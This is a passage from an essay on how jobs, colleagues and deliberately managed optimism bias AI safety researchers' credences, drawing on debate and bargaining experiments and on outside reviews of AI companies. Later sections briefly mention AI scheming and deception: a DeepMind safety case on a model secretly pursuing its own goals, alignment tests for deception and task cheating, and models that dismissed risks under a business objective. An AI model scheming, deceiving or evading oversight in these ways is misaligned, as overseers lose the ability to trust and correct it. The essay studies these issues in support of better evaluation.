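Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation they were 7 percentage points apart on the facts, with each side leaning towards those that supported its case. They were also 6 points apart on whether the proposing side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. After an hour of hearing the opposing case, the gaps were 5 points on the facts and 8 on the predictions. At two of the tournaments the economists asked about the facts again on the second day, and 80% of the post-debate gap remained. The economists could not follow the debaters beyond that.

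Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Among the more experienced half of the debaters, opposing sides were about 4 points apart on the facts, compared with 10 among the rest, but experience did not narrow their disagreement about which side would win. Debate judges predicted the bias and slightly overestimated it, so debaters evidently develop it even though people in debating know about it.

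The two sides moved about equally far from the judges' own answers, so each moved 3 or 4 points. A shift of that size would take the researcher from 0.2 to about 0.24, well short of the 0.6 she wants. A job lasts for years and might move her further, but we can't tell how much further from what happens in 15 minutes.

Experiments with a mock lawsuit suggest that an assigned role can shift expectations. In the 1990s, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues gave students 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. Students on both sides read the same pages and predicted what a judge had awarded. Schwardmann and colleagues report that in the 1993 experiment, those on the motorcyclist's side predicted $14,527 more on average than those on the driver's side.

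In 1995 Babcock and colleagues told some people which side they were on before they read the testimony, and told others afterwards. When people knew their roles first, the two sides' predictions were further apart, by about 0.9 of a standard deviation in Schwardmann and colleagues' calculation, and pairs failed to settle more often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and got broadly similar results, though the effect on predictions was less than half as large.

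The role seems to work largely by changing how people read. If wanting to win were enough to shift a forecast, the order should have made little difference, because everyone knew their side before they made a prediction. The researcher reached her estimate of 0.2 before she applied anywhere, so a new job may do little to change her view of the audits she has already weighed. It would have more effect on how she reads results that come out after she joins. In a later experiment, people who wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating no longer showed the bias. She could protect herself the same way, though she would have a reason not to if she changed jobs in order to become hopeful.

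In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) used a role that involved almost no reading or arguing. Participants in one experiment learned about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzling $1.5 million. The psychologists told some outright that he had stolen the money and others that hackers had framed him, then assigned each participant to defend or prosecute him in a game. Defenders had to press the space bar as fast as possible whenever the word "GUILTY" appeared under his photograph, and prosecutors did the same with "INNOCENT". The five best players in each role would earn $10.

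Across ten experiments with 3,104 people, having a reason to advocate changed what participants believed about character, guilt and punishment. The bias appeared even when the psychologists paid people to be accurate, and even among professional lawyers, who are trained to think they can argue for a client without coming to believe him. These judgements are softer than a probability that alignment will succeed, and pressing a space bar for a bonus is unlike most advocacy. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that someone can keep her job from influencing her credences by resolving to. The researcher can't make her credence 0.6 by choice, and once a role had begun to shift it, she might not be able to reverse the shift by choice either.

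Whether a job made the researcher more or less optimistic would depend on her task as much as on her employer. A person who presents a company's safety case to regulators has to argue that its models are safe, while a colleague assigned to break the same models has to argue that they aren't. The researcher's testing work may already have pushed her estimate 0.2 below what a neutral reader would give.

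### When colleagues make the truth harder to face

A job also makes a person's future depend on what her colleagues do. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) analyzed how this dependence affects the way people treat bad news, building on his earlier work with Tirole on selective memory in individuals.

In his model, the members of a group work on a shared project and receive the same news about it. When the news is bad, each member can face it and stop working, or put it out of mind and carry on. People enjoy looking forward to success and suffer from expecting failure, which gives them some reason to put bad news out of mind. But someone who ignores the news keeps working on a project she should have dropped.

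Suppose the project will bring each member 1 if it is sound. If it is flawed, each will lose 1 if everyone carries on and get 0 if everyone stops. A fifth of what happens to a member depends on her own choice and four-fifths on the choices of the others. (These numbers and the ones below are invented to fit the model.)

Now bad news arrives. If the others face it, they will stop, and a member who also faces it will expect 0 instead of the 1 she had hoped for. If the others ignore it, they will carry on and cause her 0.8 of harm, so facing the news means expecting −0.8. Ignoring the news therefore spares her a fall in expectations of 1 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

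Whether she is among realists or deniers, she loses 0.25 by ignoring the news, with 0.05 coming from wasted effort and 0.2 from the harm her own work does. Suppose she values a pleasant expectation at a fifth of the thing expected and completely forgets that she ignored the news. Denial is then worth 0.2 to her among realists, so she would face the news, but 0.36 among deniers, so she would ignore it.

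Under Bénabou's "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle, other people's optimism can make the truth more painful and so harder to face. If members' fates are closely enough connected, a group can settle into shared realism or shared denial in response to the same news. Nobody has to lie, punish dissenters or assume that colleagues know something they don't. The effect reverses when carrying on does some good even after bad news, as in a losing sports team. Other people's optimism then makes the truth less painful and easier to face. Bénabou regards this optimism as useful morale, provided the downsides of keeping it up aren't too great.

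He thinks shared denial is most likely in enterprises whose members can't easily leave and whose technology is new, complex and usually profitable but could lead to disaster. Where managers' mistakes hurt workers far more than workers' mistakes hurt managers, workers also tend to adopt their managers' way of treating bad news.

An AI company fits the part about technology almost perfectly, but it is less clear that its staff can't leave. Skilled AI researchers can find other work, and Garriga-Alonso left his job. Yet being able to leave may not help much. Bénabou notes that Enron employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the energy company's stock, and most never sold, although they could have at nearly any point before it collapsed.

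However, the model is hard to apply specifically to companies, because nobody could escape an AI catastrophe by resigning. In the model, people turn to denial because other people's recklessness will harm them. A misaligned AI could harm a schoolteacher as much as an engineer, so both have this motive. The engineer has further motives, such as hopes of wealth and pride in her work. Denial is more likely in the model when success is more attractive, so company staff may still be more prone to it than teachers because of what they hope to gain.

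If one company's staff faced bad news and stopped work, its competitors might carry on, and the staff would avoid very little of the harm. The outcome would then depend on how realistic the whole industry is. Engineers at one company might ignore bad news because they expect engineers at another to ignore it too.

The model also assumes that members can forget bad news, or at least stop thinking about it. This is difficult when journalists and critics keep bringing it up, and when OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of their own agents' misbehaviour. Bénabou recommends arranging such reminders in advance, for example by protecting whistle-blowers, because people who are already in denial will not welcome them. His evidence that firms have behaved as the model describes comes mostly from case studies and official inquiries, including those into NASA's two space shuttle disasters. He wrote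 that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market. His argument makes shared denial in an AI company plausible, and the companies' incentives make it worth looking for, but neither is evidence that it has happened.

### Who joins and who changes

Practising lawyers also make forecasts that favour their own side, but lawyers partly choose their clients and may have taken a case because they already thought it was strong. The same selection problem affects every comparison of views about alignment between company staff, academics and independent safety researchers.

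Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, half with a credence of 0.7 that alignment will succeed and half with a credence of 0.3. AI companies hire 60% of the hopeful half and 20% of the other half, perhaps because fewer of the worried ones apply. The companies then employ 300 hopeful researchers and 100 worried ones, with an average credence of 0.6. The average among the 600 who work elsewhere is 0.43. Company researchers would be 17 percentage points more optimistic on average than the others, even though nobody had changed their mind.

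Employers may widen such a gap without trying to. Bénabou mentions earlier work on how managers with a strong vision of their firm's future attract employees who already share it. Resignations can also change the average credence of the staff who remain, raising it if the people who leave have become alarmed and lowering it if they have come to think the problem is solved, as Garriga-Alonso had when he resigned.

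Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, said in a 2019 interview that he saw about a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. He was then a doctoral student at Berkeley and joined DeepMind afterwards. His optimism came before the job, but someone who knew only his employer and his estimate might have concluded that the job had caused it.

Even staff who change their minds after being hired may, like Leike in 2025, be responding to test results that outsiders haven't seen. To separate the effect of the job from the effect of the evidence, researchers could ask applicants for their credences before the company made its hiring decisions, and again a year later. They could then compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups would have started out much alike. If only the accepted group had become more hopeful,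 the job would be responsible in some way. The researchers would still have to show both groups the same new findings and ask for their interpretations, to learn whether the staff knew more or interpreted the evidence differently.

Choosing friends raises a similar problem. An informed person's belief that alignment will probably succeed is some evidence that it will, so the researcher could reasonably move her estimate towards that of a hopeful colleague she happened to meet. But if half the field puts the chance of success at 0.6, and she picks five lunch companions because they are in that half, she learns nothing new about alignment from their agreement. She may still find it convincing if she hears it every day, and a person who wanted to raise her credence by choosing her company would be relying on that effect.

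### A letter that an optimist could sign

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. One early copy lists 1,171 signatories, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) soon reported a higher total.

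The signatures show that people who work for an AI company can admit its work is dangerous. The signers include Dario Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, the head of safety and alignment at Google. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that the world was "locked in a deadly race". Matthew Rahtz, who has evaluated AI capabilities for three years and now works at Google, called the recent pace of progress a shock.

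But most signatories weren't defying their employers. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported statements of support from OpenAI and Anthropic. On the day the letter appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that companies might have to pace development. Bénabou's model suggests that staff might take their view of bad news from their leaders. If so, staff at these companies could learn concern from their leaders as easily as complacency.

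Signing doesn't show how likely someone thinks alignment is to succeed. Someone 90% confident of success could sign, because a 10% chance of losing control of AI is reason enough to want a way to slow its development. She might be that confident partly because she expects governments to create one. Signatories also had other worries, such as cyberattacks and whether AI would serve the public interest. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

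In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised the drafters for wording that let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. He also concluded that many employees of the major companies were "terrified". Some clearly are, judging by their comments, but signatures on a letter worded to suit people with very different views aren't good evidence of how frightened the signers are.

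He reproduced Andrew Trask's count of how many people at each company had signed by the evening of 28 July, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign as Google's. Perhaps Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, or perhaps people start worrying once they work there. Its chief executive had signed, which may have made others feel free to, and the organisers may have known more people there to ask. The count is consistent with all these explanations. The 96% who hadn't signed don't all share an opinion, since they include people who opposed the letter, people who never saw it and, presumably, many people in non-technical jobs such as sales and accounting.

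The letter is also compatible with Bengio's remark that staff at these companies are prone to motivated cognition. Its drafters attributed the danger to competition and asked governments for help, so an employee could sign it and still believe that her own work is good for the world. A statement that her own team should stop would have been much harder to reconcile with that belief.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. This may be how the statement affects expectations inside the companies. Suppose 12 members of a 20-person team have a credence of 0.6 that alignment will succeed and the other 8 have a credence of 0.2, for an average of 0.44. If the worried members keep quiet because each thinks the others would disapprove, a newcomer hears only 0.6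 and assumes the whole team agrees. A public list of worried colleagues corrects her mistake without any new evidence about AI.

### Where people expect the worst

Some online forums and research groups have the opposite norm, and optimists there may keep quiet, perhaps for fear of seeming naive or being suspected of wanting a job at an AI company. If the 12 members of that team were at 0.2 and the 8 were at 0.6, the average would be 0.36, but a newcomer would hear only 0.2 if the hopeful members said nothing.

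Selection and roles also shape expectations here. Frightened people have more reason than calm ones to read a forum about catastrophe and stay on it. Someone who campaigns to stop AI development has to argue every week that it is dangerous, and the debating experiments suggest that this would raise her estimate of the danger somewhat, even if the danger is real. Her salary and reputation may also depend on alignment being hard, just as an engineer's may depend on it being manageable.

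Bénabou's main argument applies less easily to shared pessimism. His group members put bad news out of mind because it hurts, so he needs a different motive to explain why anyone would put good news out of mind. He suggests in a footnote that some people may dislike disappointment more than they enjoy hope. Such people would rather expect failure and be pleasantly surprised, and a group of them could become pessimistic together. He thinks this is less relevant to how people actually behave. In AI safety, respect and friendship are probably stronger motives. A man whose closest friends have reorganised their lives around a coming catastrophe would risk both by telling them he no longer expects it.

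Still, members of these communities give different estimates. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, put the total risk of an irreversible AI catastrophe at 10–20% in 2022, and the blogger Scott Alexander put it at about 33% in 2023. In 2021 John Wentworth, an independent researcher, gave his own plan for solving alignment a better than even chance of working in time. One participant collected these statements, along with Shah's, to rebut the charge that everyone there is a pessimist. A list compiled for that purpose isn't evidence of what is typical, but it does show that people could express hope and remain respected. Most of these people are also well known, and a newcomer with no reputation might find it harder to disagree.

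Suppose the researcher has spent years among people who expect catastrophe. She joins a hopeful team, and after a year her estimate has risen from 0.2 to 0.35, although she can't name a finding that changed her mind. Her new colleagues may have pushed her estimate up, or her old ones may have been keeping it down. She can't tell which from how convinced she feels, since the debaters on both sides felt convinced too. She would do better to give the evidence to someone who has belonged to neither group and has no side to argue. The judges at the debating tournaments were in that position, and their estimates fell between those of the two sides.

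## What deliberately managed optimism does to judgement

Suppose the researcher finds a way to make herself more optimistic. After a year of hopeful reading on a cheerful team, her credence that alignment will succeed has risen to 0.6, and she no longer loses afternoons to dread. She knows of no finding that justifies the change. She now manages her optimism, keeping her credence at that level because it helps her. But her job is still to test AI models, and other people act on what she tells them.

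### A false belief in a compartment

In early 2014 Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Dark Arts of Rationality*, a defence of managed belief. He wrote that some beliefs he knew to be wrong made him more productive, and that he kept them in separate mental compartments. For example, he thought it moderately likely that he could eventually understand any idea another person had understood, but when a technical subject overwhelmed him, he entered a compartment in which he was 100% certain that he could. In another compartment, he believed that his willpower never ran out. He knew that it did, but telling himself otherwise stopped him from quitting at the first sign of tiredness.

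His argument starts from the fact that nobody can just decide to be motivated. A certainty may motivate people more than a probability, and because people are good at being inconsistent, they can act on the certainty while they study and consult their real beliefs about everything else. One reader said that keeping his bedside clock fifteen minutes fast got him out of bed sooner, even though he knew it was fast.

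When another reader asked how to build a compartment, Soares advised collecting every reason for the belief, however weak, and ignoring every reason against it. He said to let successes strengthen the belief but not to let failures weaken it. In the post, he also told readers to keep these beliefs contained and check them against their actual ones.

Soares has since disowned the post. In a note he seems to have added in 2023, he says readers can get all the benefits "without once compromising your epistemics". Yudkowsky makes a similar claim for his own method, which separates questions of fact from the benefits of any particular answer. If they are right, nobody needs the false beliefs. But in 2014 Soares had found no honest substitute that worked for him. The researcher may be in the same position, so Soares's old argument still needs an answer.

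### Gloom as a bias to correct

A milder defence of managed optimism involves no false beliefs. Some people are too gloomy, and looking for good news may make them more accurate.

Suppose the researcher checks her old forecasts and finds that she gave 50 things a 0.2 chance and 17 of them happened. For claims like these, 0.34 would have been a better estimate. She could write 0.34 whenever she is inclined to write 0.2. She could also look for the encouraging facts she tends to miss, which might show her why she was wrong. Either change would improve her judgement.

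This defence is sound if she has the record. With it, she can show that the bias exists, and she can tell when to stop correcting for it by checking her forecasts until they match events. Without it, she only suspects that she is too gloomy, and wanting to be at 0.6 gives her a motive to suspect that. Even with the record, she may not be too gloomy about alignment, because a person can be too pessimistic about her own experiments and still be too optimistic about her field.

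If she doesn't know which way she leans, she could ask a colleague to pick twenty recent papers at random, then read them all herself. That would correct a reading list that was too gloomy or too rosy.

### Reading that encourages her either way

The main criticism of managed optimism is that someone who filters evidence to make herself believe something also becomes less able to notice if the belief is false. The earlier example of the ten findings shows how, if each good finding doubles the odds that alignment will succeed and each bad one halves them. The researcher reads every good finding but only two in every five bad ones.

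Suppose alignment is going to fail, so that about five of the next fifteen findings will be good and ten bad. Each good finding doubles a reader's odds that alignment will succeed, and each bad one halves them. A colleague who starts with a credence of 0.2 and reads all fifteen will end below 0.01, after a net five halvings. The researcher also starts at 0.2, but she reads all five good findings and only four of the bad ones, so her credence rises to 0.33.

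If alignment were going to succeed, about ten findings would be good and five bad. She would read all ten good ones and two of the bad ones, and her credence in success would rise above 0.98. So her reading makes her more optimistic in both cases, even when alignment is going to fail and she most needs a warning. As before, if she corrected for the filter, she would lose the optimism it had given her.

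Soares applied the same rule inside his compartments, counting successes and ignoring failures. He used his real beliefs, outside the compartments, to notice when something was wrong. This is safer than the researcher's method as long as those beliefs stay undistorted.

### The same 0.15 in two decisions

An inflated credence does harm when it changes a decision. Suppose optimism adds 0.15 to the researcher's estimates, and she faces two choices. (The numbers are invented.)

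Suppose a research project requires an investment of 1 and returns 10 if it works. A researcher honestly puts its chance of success at 0.08, so the average return is 0.8 and she should expect to lose 0.2. If deliberate optimism inflates her estimate to 0.23, she expects to gain 1.3 instead.

The other choice is whether to deploy an AI system. Deployment gains 1 if the system is aligned and loses 9 if it isn't, so it is worth doing only if the chance of alignment is above 0.9. Her honest credence is 0.8, which gives deployment an expected gain of 0.8 and an expected loss of 1.8, for a net loss of 1.0. But her inflated credence is 0.95, so she recommends deploying.

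| | Project | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Result if it goes well | +9 | +1 |
| Result if it goes badly | −1 | −9 |
| Credence needed to break even | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Honest credence | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Inflated credence | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Average result at the inflated credence | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Average result at the honest credence | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Von Wendt, the novelist who defined optimism as a bias, argued that it can be beneficial when the possible loss is limited and the possible gain is large, even if the bet loses on average. Twenty publishers rejected his first book, and nobody wanted the next two. His fourth became a bestseller, and he has now published almost 70 books. He guessed that he had spent about 80% of his time on efforts that failed, but he never took on large debts or risked his family's security. He would not apply the same attitude to aircraft safety, eating unknown mushrooms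 or a race to build AI more capable than people.

The two examples support his view that optimism is worse for the deployment than for the project, with an average loss of 1.0 compared with 0.2. But they don't show that optimism is good for the project. A researcher who took on 25 such projects would put in 25 units, see about two projects succeed and get back 20 units.

The difference in average loss also depends on how far her honest credence is below the break-even point, not only on the limited downside. In both bets the good result is 10 better than the bad one, so the average loss is ten times that distance, which is 0.02 for the project and 0.1 for the deployment. If her honest credence in the system had been 0.88, deploying it would also have lost 0.2 on average. The limited downside does guarantee that, however wrong she is about the project, she can't lose more than 1 and can try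 again next year. If the loss of 9 from deployment stands for a catastrophe, there may be no second attempt.

Von Wendt could reply that the table leaves out what failure teaches, since his rejected novels may have taught him how to write the successful one. That is a good reason to try, but not to be optimistic. If the lessons of a failed project are worth 0.3, the project gains slightly on average at her honest estimate of 0.08, and she should do it without inflating that estimate. The same applies to his point that a population of risk-takers spreads further and adapts better than one of careful realists, because if other people gain from her long shots, she can count their gains when deciding.

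Von Wendt's stronger reply is that confidence produces effort. The project would break even if confidence raised its real chance of success from 0.08 to 0.1, and good morale might do that. The deployment would need a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and morale can't help with that, because developers have already trained the system and the researcher's mood won't change whether it is aligned. So von Wendt is partly right. The added effort can sometimes justify optimism about a project that depends on the optimist's own work, but a limited downside alone doesn't justify taking a losing bet.

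He also advised people with a promising approach to AI safety to forget about its chance of success, unless they had a better idea that was more likely to succeed. But they can't tell whether they have one without the probabilities he told them to forget. A funder who likes long shots can avoid this problem by keeping the honest estimate of 0.08 and openly deciding to pay for projects that lose a little on average. The researcher who manages her credence about alignment can't limit the effect to her choice of projects, because she also uses that credence to judge systems.

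### What her colleagues hear

The owner of the fast clock knew to subtract fifteen minutes, but a guest who hadn't been told would leave for the station early. The researcher's colleagues make the same mistake if they take her 0.6 as her reading of the evidence.

Suppose a colleague is at 0.2 on his own evidence and respects the researcher's judgement. When she tells him 0.6, he assumes that she has seen findings he hasn't. To move her from 0.2 to 0.6, those findings must have multiplied her odds by six, so he multiplies his own odds by six and also arrives at 0.6. Then a newcomer at 0.2 talks to both of them, takes their views as independent, and multiplies the odds by 36, from 1:4 to 9:1, which gives 0.9. If the researcher later hears that a bright newcomer is at 0.9, she may feel that her optimism was right, even though no one in this chain has learned anything about AI.

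The colleague's mistake is natural, because much of the evidence about advanced AI is private and other people's confidence is often the only sign an outsider has of what they know. Von Wendt made a related complaint about well-known researchers who call themselves optimists. He said that optimism is contagious and that people who want to be hopeful look for confirmation.

Shared optimism also makes combined evidence look stronger than it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that having AI agents do much of the research on alignment could mislead people into trusting a dangerous system, even if no agent sabotaged the work. One reason is that a judgement of safety combines many pieces of evidence, which may share the same errors because the studies use the same assumptions and methods and the human researchers have the same biases. Suppose each of three reviewers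 has a one in ten chance of missing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If a shared hope causes all their mistakes, all three will miss it one time in ten, and their agreement will look just as reassuring.

The researcher could prevent most of this by giving two numbers, as in "My evidence supports 0.2, but I work as if it were 0.6." Her colleagues could then use the first and ignore the second. But she can do this only if she still knows the first number. If she reached 0.6 by reading selectively and has forgotten what she skipped, she will sincerely report 0.6 as what her evidence supports.

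### The test she no longer runs

Optimism can also stop a person from checking whether she is right, even if she has no wish to avoid bad news, because someone who is already confident has less reason to run a test.

Suppose a further test is available for the same deployment. An aligned system passes it nine times in ten, and a misaligned one passes one time in ten. Running it loses her 0.4, mostly through delay. Without the test, at her honest credence of 0.8, she would not deploy the system and would gain nothing. If she ran the test and deployed only after a pass, her average gain before subtracting that loss would be (0.8 × 0.9 × 1) − (0.2 × 0.1 × 9) = 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54. This is more than the 0.4 she would lose by testing, so she should run the test.

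At the inflated 0.95, she expects to gain 0.5 by deploying at once and 0.81 by testing first, before subtracting 0.4 for the test. The test therefore seems to add only 0.31, which is less than 0.4, so she skips it. Testing first would actually have gained 0.14 on average, after subtracting the 0.4, while deploying at once loses 1.0 on average.

A researcher who wants to stay optimistic about alignment knows which tests are likely to disappoint her, and she can skip them. If she runs the others and reports them accurately, everything in her report will be true. Other people can find and dispute a bad result that is on record, but a reviewer who checks only the results she reports won't discover that a test is missing.

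OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders look for gaps of this kind. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI studying the scope and quality of the company's alignment tests, including how well they capture deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on assigned tasks. An outsider can notice a missing test, whether the cause was optimism, lack of time or oversight.

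### Whether the compartments hold

The researcher would avoid all three harms if she could be at 0.6 when she starts an experiment and at 0.2 when she reads its results. Soares claimed to do something like this. His technique depends on keeping beliefs in one part of the mind from affecting judgements in another.

There is reason to think that minds keep some beliefs apart. In *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010), Anna Salamon, whose account of "believing in" something came up earlier, asks how to design a creature that learns from evidence. She points out that it would have far too many beliefs to revise each one after every new fact. It would therefore miss some revisions by accident, even if it had no tendency to protect pleasant beliefs from threatening evidence.

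This makes it plausible that Soares is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that he can control how. He needs to keep the beliefs that energise him separate from the beliefs he forecasts with. If beliefs become separated by accident, last week's test results might just as easily fail to affect his forecasts.

Some of the evidence described earlier suggests that beliefs adopted for one purpose spread into other judgements. Both the players in Arnold's puzzle exercise and the people assigned to defend or prosecute an accused man came to believe what suited their task. But none of them was trying to keep those beliefs separate from their other judgements, and practice might help people do so.

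A person's accurate beliefs can also weaken the ones they have compartmentalised. One reader of Soares's post said that partly compartmentalised megalomaniac beliefs had driven a year of rapid improvement, but that much of his drive faded once he came to feel, and not just know, that they were inaccurate. Reports like this come from people who chose to comment on the technique, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

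The researcher also has a harder task than Soares had with his willpower. His body would eventually correct him if he told himself that he couldn't get tired, but nothing comparable corrects a hopeful reading of an ambiguous audit. She would have to adopt the optimism to begin a difficult experiment and drop it before she looked at the results, perhaps several times a day. Another of Soares's readers suggested wearing a special hat or amulet while using the false beliefs, as a reminder to drop them afterwards. She could try writing her forecasts in a separate notebook, away from the team, but her mood might still affect them.

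Even the checks Soares recommended are hard to use well. If she often reminds herself that the evidence supports 0.2, the 0.6 may stop helping her. If she rarely does, she may not notice that it has spread to her other judgements.

### Safeguards

Since her compartments may fail, she needs precautions that don't depend on them. She could record predictions before she knows the results. Suppose she gives each of twenty models a 0.95 chance of passing an audit, when 0.8 would be accurate. She would expect one failure but get about four on average. If 0.95 were right, four or more failures would occur less than 2% of the time, so she could hardly blame bad luck. At the true rate of 0.8, she has about a 59% chance of seeing four or more failures, so twenty forecasts would expose an inflation of 0.15 slightly more often than not. Her credence that alignment will be solved can't be checked this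 way, because it concerns a single outcome that she may learn about too late.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that public commitments made in advance limit the effect of hope on judgement. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements that an American government institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Only 2 of the 25 trials published later, after researchers had begun registering that measure beforehand, reported one. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed too, including the standard treatments that new drugs had to improve on.

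Recording a prediction doesn't make anyone learn from it. Arnold's first three players hardly lowered their estimates after each failure. Arnold had made informal predictions for decades and still found he was poorly calibrated when he began writing forecasts down. He also says it takes effort to turn a research plan into something one can bet on, and he expects most people don't do it.

Recorded predictions are more useful when someone has decided in advance what will happen if they fail. The researcher could agree with her team, before an audit, that they won't release the model if it attempts sabotage in more than two of 1,000 runs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends something similar for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked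 the ability to do severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers pointed out that the company was working to improve some of the abilities that the model had to lack for the argument to hold. They wanted the argument to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A condition set in advance can still be too weak. According to one critic, Anthropic's test of whether Claude Opus 4.5 could automate AI research relied on a survey of employees, and the company would count the model as below the threshold if most of them thought it couldn't do a junior researcher's job. The critic noted that even a quarter of them thinking it could would be a lot of evidence that it might. People can also explain away a result that crosses the threshold, so someone without a stake in the release should decide whether the model has crossed it.

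A survey of Anthropic employees illustrates the trouble with basing a release decision on what staff believe. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the survey, which covered Claude Opus 4.6's capabilities rather than its alignment. Anthropic had to judge whether the model could automate research, and because most of the company's tests had become too easy for it, the judgement depended mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who chose it might have thought the chance was 1% or 49%.

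Five of the 16 participants first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. It said the five had been considering an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

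Following up only the worrying answers to a survey can bias its results, even if everyone is honest. Suppose four employees misread a question, and as a result two give answers that are too worrying and two give answers that are too reassuring. A manager who follows up only the worrying answers will correct the first two mistakes and leave the other two in place.

METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because experienced programmers in its earlier 2025 trial had thought that AI tools made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them by 19%. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied substantially on other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option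 for chances below 1%.

METR could do this partly because it didn't share the motive of the people it was checking. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case were also outsiders, six people working about a day a week for three months. DeepMind had argued that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm. In response, the reviewers pointed to two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 an error in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital over $460 million after 45 minutes. Both required only privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth. DeepMind could answer that careless staff are a poor model for an AI that its overseers already suspect, but the examples still weaken the claim that stealth is necessary.

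The reviewers name confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as reasons for outside review. Their findings show that outsiders can find gaps in a company's argument, but not that bias caused the gaps, because nobody compared the reviewers with equally skilled insiders given the same time.

Companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with over 100 signatories, asks that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings, and that companies encourage them to publish their disagreements. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR staff would get access much like that of employees. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval,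 apart from limited redactions. Anthropic had held a general right to veto METR's review of the survey but didn't use it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups the following month. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the staff's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. One of the four groups is to spend four months at the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the group may publish the limits on its access, which would at least let readers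 see what the evaluators could not check.

Outsiders have motives too. A group that hopes for another invitation may soften its report, and one with a reputation for finding dangers may be slow to report that it found none. Using several groups with different motives helps, provided those motives don't all bias them in the same direction. Replacing human reviewers with AI might not help. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that language models given a business objective identified the same risks in the same evidence but rated them differently and gave reasons to dismiss concerns. This happened even when their instructions warned that missing a real risk would be costly. An AI reviewer with the company's goals in its instructions could therefore be biased in the same direction as the company's staff.

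### Managed pessimism

Soares's own example about AI was pessimistic. He had made himself believe intuitively that a dangerous AI would arrive within fifteen years, because a deadline made him work harder. When he thought about it explicitly, he expected it to take decades, with wide uncertainty and some chance that other dangers would come first. He called this technique unhealthy and warned of guilt and intense stress. The fifteen years end in 2029. If the deadline turns out to be about right, that will be luck, since he chose it for its effect on his work.

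Deliberately managed fear misleads colleagues in the same way as managed optimism. If a campaigner puts the probability of disaster at 0.9 when her evidence supports 0.5, because the higher figure gets people to act, listeners who treat it as independent evidence will become too frightened and may frighten others. She will also have less reason to run a test that could reassure her. One reader who had tried the technique called it a bad idea and said it is hard to update rationally on new evidence when one's intuitions are utterly convinced. He later added that it had caused "a ton of burnout and emotional trauma".

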